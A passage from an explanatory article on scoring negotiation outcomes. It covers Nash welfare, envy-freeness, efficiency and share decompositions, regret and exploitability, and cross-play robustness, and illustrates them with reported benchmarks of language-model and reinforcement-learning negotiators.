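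Whether to average payoffs before scoring them or score each talk first depends on whether the same parties keep meeting, as with the frontier over several talks. Suppose two parties toss a coin for an indivisible item worth 10 to each. Averaging first gives each party 5, for a score of √(5 × 5) = 5. Scoring first gives √(10 × 0) = 0 whichever party wins. Nash explicitly allowed a fair bargain to be a lottery that only one party wins, and Stastny and colleagues also compute welfare from expected payoffs. But if each talk involves new clients and nobody tossed a coin, scoring each talk is more appropriate, using the minimum payoff, which needs no cut-off.

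### Would either party prefer the other's share?

When parties divide separate items, researchers can test for fairness without comparing the parties' payoffs. A division is envy-free if neither party would rather have the other's share. If two people want the same bicycle, the only envy-free division gives it to neither of them, so researchers often use a weaker test called envy-freeness up to one item (EF1). EF1 allows a party to envy the other only if removing one item from the other's share would end the envy.

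Suppose both parties value a bicycle at 8, a helmet at 2 and a lock at 1. If one takes the bicycle and the other takes the rest, the second party envies the first, but the envy ends once we remove the bicycle, so the division passes. If one party takes both the bicycle and the helmet, the division fails, because even without the bicycle, the helmet is worth more than the lock. The test is lenient when one item is worth far more than the others, since it passes the first division despite a very unequal split of 8 to 3.

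*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) recounts that the division with the highest Nash product always passes the test, as long as the value of a share is the sum of the values of its items. No other rule that ranks divisions only by the parties' payoffs can guarantee this. The paper shows that the same holds if the test allows the removal of two items, or any other fixed number.

The sum and the minimum both fail the test when two parties divide ten identical tickets, each worth 10 to party 1 and 1 to party 2. The sum is highest if party 1 gets all ten. The minimum is highest if party 1 gets one ticket, worth 10 to it, and party 2 gets nine, worth 9 to it. The Nash product is highest if each party gets five, which is the only division of all ten tickets that passes the test.

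Some tests of language models measure envy-freeness. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, reports it alongside regret and welfare. The envy-freeness rate depends on which talks it includes. Suppose the surplus in our invented talks is ten tickets, each worth 1 to either party, and pair A shares eight and wastes two.

| Pair | Share of deals that pass | Share of all talks that end in a deal that passes |
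|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| B | 80 of 80 | 80% |
| C | 99 of 99 | 99% |
| D | 0 of 100 | 0% |

The share of completed deals that are envy-free leaves out pair B's impasses and pair C's disaster. Counting impasses as ordinary outcomes wouldn't help, because two parties who both get nothing don't envy each other, so pair B would still score 100%. The tester has to divide the number of envy-free deals by the number of all talks. Even then, pair A scores 100%, because neither party envies the other over tickets that nobody received.

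## How can the size of the gain be reported apart from who gets it?

Pair A wastes a fifth of the surplus and divides the rest evenly, while pair D wastes nothing and gives party 1 nine tenths. A welfare function folds both facts into one number. When payoffs are in money, a tester can keep them apart by writing each party's gain as a product:

party's gain = surplus × efficiency × party's share

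Efficiency is the joint gain divided by the surplus, and a party's share is its gain divided by the joint gain. *PieArena* uses the same two quantities under the names "normalized total pie" and "pie share".

| Pair | Party | Surplus | Efficiency | Share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

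Party 1 gains 5 more in pair D than in pair A, but how much of that comes from less waste depends on whether we raise the efficiency or the share first. If we raise the efficiency first, party 1's gain rises from 4 to 5, and the larger share then raises it to 9, so efficiency accounts for 1 of the 5 points. If we raise the share first, the gain rises from 4 to 7.2 and then to 9, so efficiency accounts for 1.8.

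Logarithms remove this dependence on the order because they turn the product into a sum. Party 1's total difference is ln(9/4) = 0.811, of which efficiency contributes ln(1/0.8) = 0.223 and division contributes ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588. So a little over a quarter of party 1's advantage comes from a larger joint gain, and the rest from taking a larger share of it. For party 2, efficiency contributes the same 0.223 but division contributes −1.609, so its gain falls from 4 to 1.

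### Where the formula breaks down

The formula holds for a single talk and for totals over many talks, but not for averages of the separate factors. Suppose two talks each have a surplus of 10, and one ends at (9, 1) and the other at (1, 1). The average efficiency is 0.6 and party 1's average share is 0.7, so the formula gives party 1 an average gain of 4.2 per talk, when its true average is 5. The tester should instead calculate the share by dividing party 1's total gain by the total joint gain, which gives 10/12. The formula then gives the right average, 10 × 0.6 × 10/12 = 5.

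Pairs A, B and C all come out as 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 on totals. We can separate A from B by splitting the efficiency into a deal rate and an efficiency within deals. Pair A is then 10 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5, and pair B is 10 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5.

For pair C, this longer product is 10 × 0.99 × 1 × 0.5 = 4.95, but the true average gain is 4. The difference of 0.95 is party 1's loss of 95 spread over 100 talks. No deal rate or share can represent that loss, so the tester has to subtract it separately.

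An impasse has no shares, because 0/0 is undefined. Shares can be calculated when a party loses, but they are misleading. If the buyer pays 55 for the bicycle, the seller gains 15 and the buyer loses 5, so the efficiency is 1 and the shares are 150% and −50%. In pair C's disaster, each party has "50%" of a joint gain of −190, which looks like a fair split. The logarithms don't work in either case.

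### When the payoffs have no common unit

Bill and Jack's gains in Nash's barter cannot be added, so neither the efficiency nor the share is meaningful. A tester can instead use proportional efficiency and the deal's position along the frontier. To find the position, the tester scales up both gains by the same factor until they reach the frontier, then divides one party's gain at that point by the most that party could gain without leaving the other below its fallback.

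The swap of book for pen gave Bill 8 and Jack 3, and scaling it up by 1.57 leads to about (12.6, 4.7). On Nash's values, the most Bill could have gained is 18. His position is therefore 12.6/18, or 0.70, and the product has the same form as before:

8 = 18 × 0.64 × 0.70

Doubling Bill's numbers would change the 8 and the 18 but neither of the other factors. For pairs A and D, this version gives the same factors as the money version. But the two parties' positions need not add up to 1. If the boys can use lotteries, Jack's best possible gain is 8.5, so his position is 0.55, and both boys are more than halfway to their best outcome. A tester should therefore report both positions and not call either one a share.

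### Separate tests for efficiency and fairness

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two properties separately on realistic contracts. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Forty tasks have one buyer and one seller, and the other 120 have several buyers, several sellers or both. The agents see pictures and descriptions of the products and negotiate the price and terms such as delivery time or lease length. Every message must include a complete contract, and a deal requires both sides to propose the same one.

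A buyer's payoff is the most it would pay, minus the price, plus the value it places on the other terms. A seller's payoff is the price, minus its cost, plus the value it places on those terms. The price cancels out when we add the two payoffs, so changing it moves money between the parties without changing the total. The other terms can change the total because the parties value them differently, as with the delivery of the bicycle.

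Liu and colleagues divide each payoff by the largest possible joint gain. The frontier for one buyer and one seller is then the line where the two normalised gains add up to 1. They ask two questions about each agreed contract:

- Is it within 0.05 of the frontier?
- Is the product of the normalised gains at least 0.20?

On the frontier, the second test accepts any split up to about 72 to 28, since 0.72 × 0.28 is just above 0.20. Pair A fails both tests, with a total of 0.8 and a product of 0.16. Pair D passes the first test but fails the second, with a product of 0.09.

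The study used five models, each playing both buyer and seller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the frontier most often, in 21.2% of its contracts, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. But only about 40% of Claude's efficient contracts were also fair by this standard, compared with 56% of GPT-5.4's. As a result, the two models had similar shares of contracts that were both efficient and fair, at 8.5% for Claude and 8.1% for GPT-5.4. No model's share was above 8.9%.

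For the first test, in tasks with several buyers or sellers, Liu and colleagues normalise by the best joint gain that any buyer and seller could reach. Two parties can therefore agree on the best contract available to them and still fall short because one of them should have dealt with someone else. The low frontier rates reflect both poor terms and poor choice of partner.

### What a single score merges

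AgenticPay's main ranking uses one number, the GlobalScore. For a deal in round t that leaves neither side with a loss, it is

0.99^(t−1) × (10 + 80 × 4 × r1 × r2 + 10)

where r1 and r2 are the normalised gains. The first 10 is a bonus for reaching a deal and the second is labelled an efficiency bonus, but every valid deal receives both. The middle term is largest when the parties reach the frontier and split the gain evenly. A perfect deal in the first round scores 100, and a failure after the limit of 20 rounds scores about −2.6.

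In the first round, pair A's deal would score 71.2 and pair D's 48.8. Because the score uses the Nash product, an efficient split of 8 to 2 would also get 71.2.

The best published result, 42.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is ambiguous in the same way. Leaving aside the small discount for time, that score could mean that every deal was even but wasted almost half the surplus. It could also mean that no deal wasted anything and one side always took 92.5%. Liu and colleagues also report the separate measures, with failed and loss-making deals counted as zero:

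| Model | GlobalScore | Sum of gains (best 1) | Product (best 0.25) | Smaller gain (best 0.5) | Talks that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 0.54 | 0.075 | 0.148 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 0.41 | 0.060 | 0.119 | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 0.43 | 0.064 | 0.126 | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1 | 0.35 | 0.043 | 0.083 | 5.7% |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 0.29 | 0.044 | 0.085 | 8.2% |

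Claude beats GPT-5.4 on the sum, the product and the smaller gain, but GPT-5.4 has the higher GlobalScore. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.4's lower rate of timeouts. The 0.8-point difference is also within the variation between repeated runs, so it is weak evidence for ranking either model above the other.

A table with four columns can distinguish a worthless deal from no deal, and a quick deal from a slow one. They defend the combined score because a product of gains can do neither. But unlike the combined score, the table doesn't require the tester to decide how many points of fairness a faster deal is worth.

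The rankings also depend on the invented payoffs. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts with diminishing returns on the terms other than price, Claude's average product rose to 0.071 and Gemini's fell to 0.068.

### Do stronger agents enlarge the gain or take more of it?

A better agent can increase both the joint gain and its own party's share. Suppose one replaces party 1's agent in pair A and raises the efficiency from 0.8 to 1, so the joint gain grows from 8 to 10. Party 2 gained 4 before, so it is better off as long as it gets more than 40% of the new total. If party 1's share rises from 50% to 55%, both parties are better off. If it rises to 70%, party 2's gain drops from 4 to 3.

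*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* examines this question across its 5,000 games. The study varied three things:

- the agents' capability, measured by their rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and by how much text a model could generate to reason before replying;
- the number of agents, up to ten;
- how far the agents' interests conflicted.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that joint efficiency and the amount that stronger agents took from weaker ones both rose with capability. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current leading models. A larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve an agent's results. When competition was high, capability no longer helped consistently, and a stronger model could do worse than a weaker one.

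To measure extraction, the tester needs a standard for what a fair share would have been. The Princeton thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (April 2026) uses an exploitation index that compares payoffs with a fair benchmark for each game:

| Game | Fair benchmark | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing items | Nash solution | Strong signs of exploitation |
| Negotiating a diplomatic accord | Nash solution | Strong signs of exploitation |
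| Choosing shared projects to fund | Lindahl cost sharing | Trouble coordinating when money was scarce |

Under Lindahl cost sharing, each party pays towards a project according to how much it benefits. In all three games, capable models generally earned more, and competition lowered the total. But in the funding game, an agent can exploit the others only if they first agree on something to fund, which may be why exploitation was harder to see there.

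The workshop version describes treaty bargaining in the diplomatic game as more stable under capability gaps than bargaining in the other two games, but the thesis lists diplomatic accords among those with the strongest exploitation. Both can be true if stronger agents take more than their fair share in treaties but the excess grows slowly as the gap widens. Until the two results are reconciled, it seems safer to rely on the general pattern than on the ranking of the games.

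*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found that some leading models consistently dominated weaker ones across several negotiation games. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiments, however, capability mainly predicted the size of the gain. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the strongest tier captured 98.9% of the best joint profit before discounting, the middle tier 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%.

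The division of the profit depended more on which company had made the model. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. In talks between flagship models from different companies, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, despite its high efficiency. Within OpenAI's family, however, the stronger model got the larger share. A firm that upgrades its agent can therefore expect less waste, but not necessarily better terms against another company's model.

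### Shares that leave out the failures

An agent's share of the surplus is undefined when talks fail, so testers usually average shares over completed deals only. This can make an agent look tougher than it is. Suppose two sellers each hold ten easy talks and ten hard ones, all with the same available surplus. Both get 60% of the surplus in the easy talks. In the hard talks, the first seller gets 40% and the second reaches no deals.

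| Seller | Average share in completed deals | Average share of the surplus over all talks |
|---|---|---|
| Closes every deal | 50% | 50% |
| Closes only the easy deals | 60% | 30% |

The second seller never got better terms than the first. Its average is higher only because the average leaves out its worst talks. Counting each impasse as a 50% share would not solve the problem, since an agent that usually gets less than half could then raise its average by failing to reach a deal.

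It is better to compute the share over all talks and count each impasse as zero. Liu and colleagues count failures this way in the table above, and Bergemann and colleagues' ranking has the same effect.

Leaving out failed talks may have little effect if nearly every talk succeeds. Liang and Xu leave impasses out of their shares, but only 1.1% of the talks in their main experiment ended without a deal. In AgenticPay, the effect is large. InternVL3-38B captured an average of 57% of the best joint gain over agreed contracts alone, but 29% over all tasks with failures counted as zero. Gemini's average fell from 67% to 54%.

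InternVL's average fell by half, so about half of its tasks almost certainly scored zero. Only 8.2% ran out of time, and most of the other zeros were probably agreements that left one side with a loss. A tester who corrected only for missing agreements would therefore still overrate InternVL.

### Advantages that come with the role

A large share can also reflect the side an agent was on. In one part of *PieArena*, GPT-5 bargained over the price of a property with business students who had taken a negotiation course. It captured 60.3% of the surplus, but it was always the buyer, so we can't tell whether it negotiated better or had the easier role. In a second exercise, over a job offer, the researchers assigned the roles at random and GPT-5 got 46.2%, which was not significantly different from half. The two exercises also differed in other ways, including extra coaching for the students before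 the second, so we can't use the drop to measure how much being the buyer helped.

To separate the agent from the role, the tester can run the same two agents again with the roles reversed. Suppose agents X and Y get these shares:

| | X's share | Y's share |
|---|---|---|
| X sells to Y | 65% | 35% |
| Y sells to X | 45% | 55% |
| Average | 55% | 45% |

X got an average of 55% over both roles, so being X is worth only 5 points more than an even split. The first row alone suggests a much larger advantage because X was the seller there. Sellers got 65% and 55%, an average of 60%, so selling is worth 10 points more than an even split.

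A one-sided test can mislead badly. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 got 62.1% of the surplus averaged over both roles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.0%. But a tester who saw only Gemini 2.5 Flash's 57.6% as a seller and o3's 47.2% as a buyer would pick Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sellers in that tournament got about 13 points more than an even split on average.

The order of speaking can matter as well as the role, so *PieArena* balances both. Each of its 13 models met every other model six times in each role, with the first turn alternating between them. It then fits a statistical model in which the log-odds of one side's share equal the difference in skill plus effects for speaking first and for the role in that scenario.

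In a price negotiation over a service, the estimated role effect was 0.470. With that effect, two equally skilled agents would split the surplus about 62 to 38, a bigger lead than GPT-5 had over the students. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage here and would leave an agent with about 46% if the roles were otherwise equal. Leaving out the corrections for role and speaking order made the model noticeably worse at predicting the outcomes of new negotiations.

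Liang and Xu found that when flagship models from two companies negotiated, switching which one was the seller moved the buyer's share by 7 to 18 points. That swing counts the better model's advantage twice, once when it buys and once when it sells, so its average share across both roles is only 3.5 to 9 points above half.

Taking the simple average assumes that a role helps every agent equally, which is not always true. Two copies of the same model are equally skilled, so any uneven split between them must come from their roles, including what each side knows and how patient the prompt makes it. The buyers' share was 40% with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's, so the same role was a handicap for one family and an advantage for the other. The tester should report the share in each role next to the average. A firm that wants an agent only for purchasing should choose by the buyer's figures.

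## How do agents fare with unfamiliar or exploitative partners?

A firm that deploys a negotiating agent rarely gets to choose the agent on the other side. The scores so far measure how two particular agents did together, and an agent can score well because of its partner. Two agents that learn together may develop a habit, such as always splitting the money evenly, that works only because both have it.

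All 100 of pair D's deals gave party 1 nine tenths of the surplus. Party 2 may accept 1 from anybody, or it may have learned to accept 1 from this partner and would hold out for 5 with others. Party 1 may adjust to tougher partners, or it may demand 9 from everyone and get nothing from most of them. The record would be the same in every case, so a client can't use it to tell how robust an agent is (how well it does with partners it has never met) or how exploitable it is (how much it stands to lose to a partner chosen to take advantage of it).

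Evaluators test robustness by comparing self-play, where an agent bargains with the partner it trained with, to cross-play, where it bargains with an agent from a separate training run. Companies don't usually train language models in pairs, so the closest equivalent to self-play is a negotiation between two copies of one model, and negotiations between different models serve as cross-play.

### Best response and regret

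An agent's best response to a partner is the strategy that would pay the agent most against that partner. Its regret is how much more the best response would have earned than the agent did. If u1(s1, s2) is party 1's payoff when the parties use strategies s1 and s2, then

regret of party 1 = (highest u1(s, s2) over all strategies s) − u1(s1, s2)

NashConv is the sum of the parties' regrets. When it is zero, neither party could gain by changing its strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

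A demand game shows how these measures work. Two parties divide 10, and each names a whole number from 1 to 10 without seeing the other's choice. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.

If both demand 4, each could have earned 6 by demanding 6, so each has a regret of 2 and NashConv is 4. If they demand 9 and 1, or 5 and 5, NashConv is zero.

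It is also an equilibrium for both parties to demand 10. Against a partner that demands 10, every demand earns nothing, so neither party has any regret and NashConv is zero, even though they have lost the entire surplus. For both to gain, both would have to lower their demands, and regret covers only changes that one party could make by itself.

The outcomes of the four invented pairs don't determine their regrets, which depend on what other choices would have earned. But we can calculate NashConv for demands that would produce the same outcomes. (No ending of the demand game pays less than 0, so pair C can't occur in it.)

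| Pair | Demands that would produce its record | NashConv per talk |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both always demand 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| B, first version | Party 1 always demands 5; party 2 demands 5 in 80 talks and 6 in 20, at random | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, second version | Both demand 5 in 80 talks and 10 in the other 20, which they can recognise in advance | 0 |
| D | Party 1 always demands 9, party 2 always demands 1 | 0 |

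In the first version of pair B, party 2 would gain 1 per talk if it stopped asking for 6. Party 1 couldn't do better, because demanding 4 every time would prevent the impasses but still earn it only 4. In the second version, neither party can prevent the impasses alone, and neither has any regret, even though the impasse rate is still 20%. Pair A has the highest NashConv, even though it always reaches agreement. If both its parties responded to their regret by raising their demands to 6, every talk would end in impasse.

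Regret is more informative when a dispute leaves a player worse off than giving in. In the Bargaining Table game that Aharon and colleagues used, players who disagree about a disc each lose 20% of its value. If the other player's choices are fixed, a player always does best by going along with them. There are 2^k ways to divide k discs without a dispute, and these are the only equilibria. When two greedy programs fight over discs worth 104, each loses 20.8 but would have lost nothing by conceding everything, so NashConv is 41.6. NashConv now detects the dispute, but it is still far below the 145.6 that the programs wasted.

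### What does "exploitability" measure?

Researchers use the word for at least three quantities:

- the agent's own regret;
- the extra amount its partner could gain by switching to a best response;
- the agent's payoff after the partner has switched.

In a zero-sum game, where one party's gain is the other's loss, these are closely related. Suppose an agent plays rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, against a copy of itself. A win scores 1 point and a loss −1, so both average 0. The best response to this strategy is to play paper every time, which averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The agent therefore has a regret of 0.25, the amount it could have gained by always playing paper. If the copy switched to paper instead, it would gain 0.25 and the agent would average −0.25.

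The partner's gain equals the agent's loss in every zero-sum game. The agent's regret is also the same amount here because both sides use the same strategy. With two different strategies the regrets can differ, but NashConv still equals the total amount by which best-responding opponents could reduce the two strategies' payoffs below what perfect play would earn.

In bargaining, a partner's best response can hurt the agent or help it. Consider three agents for the demand game:

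- the hardliner always demands 9;
- the splitter always demands 5;
- the accommodator sees its partner's demand first and takes what is left, but never demands less than 1 (two accommodators demand 5 each).

The next table shows what happens when each of them is paired with a splitter, and then when that splitter switches to its best response.

| Agent | Payoff against the splitter | Agent's own regret | Partner's gain from switching | Agent's payoff after the switch |
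|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 0 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Splitter | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Accommodator | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The hardliner has the most regret, because it got nothing from a partner that would have given it 5. The accommodator has no regret, but its partner can gain 4 at its expense by demanding 9. The hardliner does best against a partner that responds optimally, because that partner settles for 1.

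So a tester who reports that an agent has "low exploitability" has to say which quantity they measured. The agent's loss usually matters most to its client, provided the tester also states the baseline payoff. Against a best-responding partner, and with an even split of 5 as the baseline, the accommodator loses 4, the splitter loses nothing and the hardliner gains 4.

In the demand game, a partner can always demand 10 and leave everyone with nothing, so every agent has the same worst payoff of zero. The tester therefore learns nothing about an agent by pairing it with the partner that hurts it most, and has to use partners that pursue their own payoffs instead.

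### Why stubbornness pays until it meets itself

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, compares trained agents to a house buyer in an example by the economist Thomas Schelling. The buyer acts for a board of directors that has authorised at most $16,000 and won't meet again for months. A seller who knows this has to accept the $16,000 or lose the sale. But if the seller is equally committed to $19,000, there is no sale, even if both would have liked one. Training can commit an agent in the same way, because the agent keeps bargaining as it learned to, whatever the other side does.

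We can see both effects by letting the three agents play each other. The table shows the payoff to the agent in each row.

| | Against the hardliner | Against the splitter | Against the accommodator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Splitter | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Accommodator | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.67 |

In self-play, the splitter and the accommodator look the same and the hardliner looks useless. The accommodator has the highest average over the pool and reaches a deal with every partner that leaves it something. But it keeps that advantage only if the pool doesn't change. Once other firms learn that it takes whatever is left, they will send hardliners, and it will earn 1.

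### Learners that disagree about fairness

Earlier studies of learned negotiators hadn't paired agents from independent training runs, as Stastny and colleagues pointed out in their paper on normative disagreement. They ran that test in four games:

| Game | More than one reasonable way to cooperate? | Temptation to cheat? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | No | Yes |
| Coin Game | No | Yes |
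| Repeated Bach or Stravinsky, with agreements at (4, 1) and (2, 2) | Yes | No |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. Each coin is worth 1 point to whoever picks it up, but if a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Both do best if they stick to their own colour, so they have nothing to bargain over.

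The asymmetric version has two kinds of coin. The players can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one player benefits from it more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. The total payoff is highest if the players always go for Cooperation coins. Under an egalitarian standard, the player who benefits less could occasionally take a Disagreement coin.

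Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. In LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), each agent accounts for how its own update will affect what the other learns next, and neither is told which outcome to aim for. The second method is a version of tit-for-tat in which the agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that minimises its partner's reward. It starts with the cooperative policy and switches to the punishing one when it detects cheating. Some tit-for-tat agents maximised the sum of the payoffs, and others maximised the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

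In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the other two, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and a lot when they had different ones.

The working draft by Stastny and colleagues gives average payoffs for repeated Bach or Stravinsky, based on 40 training runs:

| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
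|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Both maximise the sum, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both maximise the sum, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both penalise inequality, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both penalise inequality, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One maximises the sum, the other penalises inequality | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LOLA agents lost half of their joint payoff when they changed partners. A tester who had looked only at self-play would have concluded that LOLA had solved the game, because nearly every run had reached the frontier. But the runs had reached different points on it. Some pairs always played B, some always played S, and some alternated. Each pair's convention worked within that pair, but was of no use with an agent that had learned another one.

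The self-play results also benefit from some selection. Stastny and colleagues discarded tit-for-tat agents that were supposed to maximise the sum but had learned the equal outcome, and they tuned the training settings for good self-play. This was reasonable because they wanted to know what happens when well-trained agents clash. A developer who wants to know how often training works would have to count the discarded runs too.

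### The same clash, scored 0.12 and 0.92

For the asymmetric Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues report normalised scores, which equal 1 when the outcome is the best possible under at least one accepted welfare function. Each row of the table is an agent in one role, and each column is an agent in the other.

| | Partner accepts only the sum | Partner accepts only the inequality penalty | Partner accepts either |
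|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepts only the sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Accepts only the inequality penalty** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with matching functions scored 0.82 and 0.95. Agents with clashing functions scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles but 0.92 when the roles were reversed, which is better than two agents that both maximise the sum.

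Both numbers are plausible because the two roles in this coin game are different, although the 0.92 looks like a misprint next to the zeros that clashing agents scored in both arrangements of Bach or Stravinsky. Suppose the row agent benefits more from Cooperation coins. If it maximises the sum of payoffs, it expects its partner to leave the Disagreement coins alone. A partner that penalises inequality occasionally takes one to even things out, and the row agent treats this as cheating and starts punishing it. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing such moves.

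With the roles reversed, the agent that benefits more cares about equality. It would let its partner take a Disagreement coin, but the partner only wants to maximise the sum and never takes one, so neither agent does anything the other would punish. The score could be higher than the 0.82 of two sum-maximisers if those two sometimes mistake an innocent move for cheating, a problem that Stastny and colleagues had to reduce during development.

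This explanation depends on which player benefits more from the Cooperation coin, which the paper doesn't specify. The paper also doesn't discuss the 0.92, which could be an error. If the number is right, a tester has to report the two arrangements separately, because their average of 0.52 would suggest a moderate problem when one arrangement works well and the other fails almost completely.

### Flexible agents and their price

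The agents that accept either welfare function each start with one of the two. If an agent's partner seems to be following the other, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits neither function.

This greatly improved the arrangement that had scored 0.12, which rose to 0.91 with a flexible row agent, 0.69 with a flexible column agent, and 0.91 with both. Elsewhere the effect was mixed. Two sum-maximisers, which had scored 0.82, scored 0.85 with a flexible row agent, 0.69 with a flexible column agent, and 0.91 with both. The arrangement that had scored 0.92 fell to 0.85 with a flexible row agent and rose to 0.95 with a flexible column agent. The table has no error margins, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

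A flexible agent that meets a partner who accepts only one welfare function will end up following that function. The working draft shows what the flexible agent loses as a result in the game Bach or Stravinsky. Before playing, the agents announce which welfare functions they accept. If their lists overlap, they pick a function at random from the overlap. If not, each follows its own default and they fail to coordinate.

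| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts only the sum | Player 2 accepts only the inequality penalty | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the sum** | (4, 1) | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| **Only the inequality penalty** | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| **Either** | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

When two flexible agents play each other, player 1 averages 3 and player 2 averages 1.5. This isn't an equilibrium, because player 1 could get 4 by accepting only the sum, and player 2 could get 2 by accepting only the inequality penalty. Their regrets are 1 and 0.5, so NashConv is 1.5. If player 2 switches, it gains 0.5 and player 1 loses 1, so the partner's gain again differs from the agent's loss.

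If both players insist, they end up at (0, 0). So the flexible pair does much better than the stubborn pair, but each flexible agent gives its partner a reason to become stubborn. This problem comes from the conflict of interest. The draft shows that in a game where the players only want to make the same choice and don't care which, accepting every option is always at least as good as accepting one.

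### The limit on robustness

Stastny and colleagues show that there is a limit to how well better training can make agents both handle every partner and resist exploitation. This limit follows from the definition of equilibrium.

Suppose there are two norms, X and Y, and each is an equilibrium when both players follow it. In Bach or Stravinsky, X could be "both play B", which pays (4, 1), and Y could be "both play S", which pays (2, 2). Now suppose player 1 follows X and player 2 follows Y.

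1. Player 1 faces a partner that follows Y. Because Y is an equilibrium, player 1 can't do better against this partner than by following Y too. So it gets at most what it would get under Y, which is 2.
2. Player 2 faces a partner that follows X. Because X is an equilibrium, player 2 gets at most what it would get under X, which is 1.

The clash can therefore yield payoffs of at most (2, 1), so neither player gets more than it would have got by giving in. This limit holds even if the agents can talk first, and without special care they may end up far below it, as in this game, where they get (0, 0). Stastny and colleagues also prove that in some repeated games, two agents that each punish every departure from their own norm will end up punishing each other forever.

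The paper makes a slightly stronger claim, that each player gets at most the smaller of its payoffs under the two norms. This is true when each player insists on the norm it prefers, as above, because giving in then means accepting the smaller payoff. It doesn't follow when each player defers to the norm the other prefers. If player 1 follows Y and player 2 follows X, the equilibrium property only implies that player 1 gets at most 4 and player 2 at most 2. The agents that scored 0.92 may be an example. If the favoured player was willing to share but its partner didn't insist on sharing, the favoured player could have earned more than the smaller of its two payoffs.

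The trade-off appears when an agent tries to beat the limit. Suppose player 1 normally plays B but always switches to S if player 2 insists. Player 2 then gets 2 by insisting and 1 by accepting B, so it will insist. Player 1's switch makes a clash more likely because it makes the clash less harmful to player 2.

An agent can still recover something from a stubborn partner without giving it a reason to insist. If player 1 responds by playing S at random half of the time, the partner averages 1, exactly what it would have got by accepting B, so it gains nothing by being stubborn. Player 1 also averages 1, so both do better than they would at (0, 0). But player 1 has to know its partner's payoffs to choose the right probability. Stastny and colleagues also gave their agents this information, and they acknowledge that real negotiators often won't have it.

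*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduces a test suite of games for two to sixteen players, reports that agents trained to maximise the group's reward were often less robust in new social situations than agents trained to maximise their own. Many of the games involve no bargaining, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that a high joint payoff in training does not guarantee that agents will do well with unfamiliar partners.

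### Ranking language models in a pool

A tester with many agents can treat the choice of agent as a game. Each firm picks an agent to send, and its payoff is that agent's average earnings against the agents that other firms send. Smithline and colleagues built such a game from agents dividing items that each side valued differently. The agents included nine versions of language models, fixed heuristics, and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

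Their method estimates the average payoff for the agents in the pool, finds equilibria of the resulting game, and then scores each agent by its regret. An agent's regret is how much less a firm would earn by sending it than by sending the best available agent, when everyone else plays the equilibrium.

For example, when firms can send a hardliner, a splitter or an accommodator, their earnings depend on the equilibrium. In one equilibrium, every firm sends a splitter and earns 5, and no firm could earn more by switching to another agent. In another, 80% of firms send hardliners and 20% send accommodators. A hardliner then earns 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and an accommodator earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. A splitter would earn only 0.2 × 5 = 1.

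| Agent | Regret when everyone sends splitters | Regret when 80% send hardliners and 20% send accommodators |
|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 5 | 0 |
| Splitter | 0 | 0.8 |
| Accommodator | 0 | 0 |

The hardliner is the worst choice at one equilibrium and among the best at the other. Firms also earn much less at the second equilibrium, so low regret there doesn't mean that an agent benefits anyone. Smithline and colleagues therefore make their results more useful by reporting welfare and envy-freeness alongside regret.

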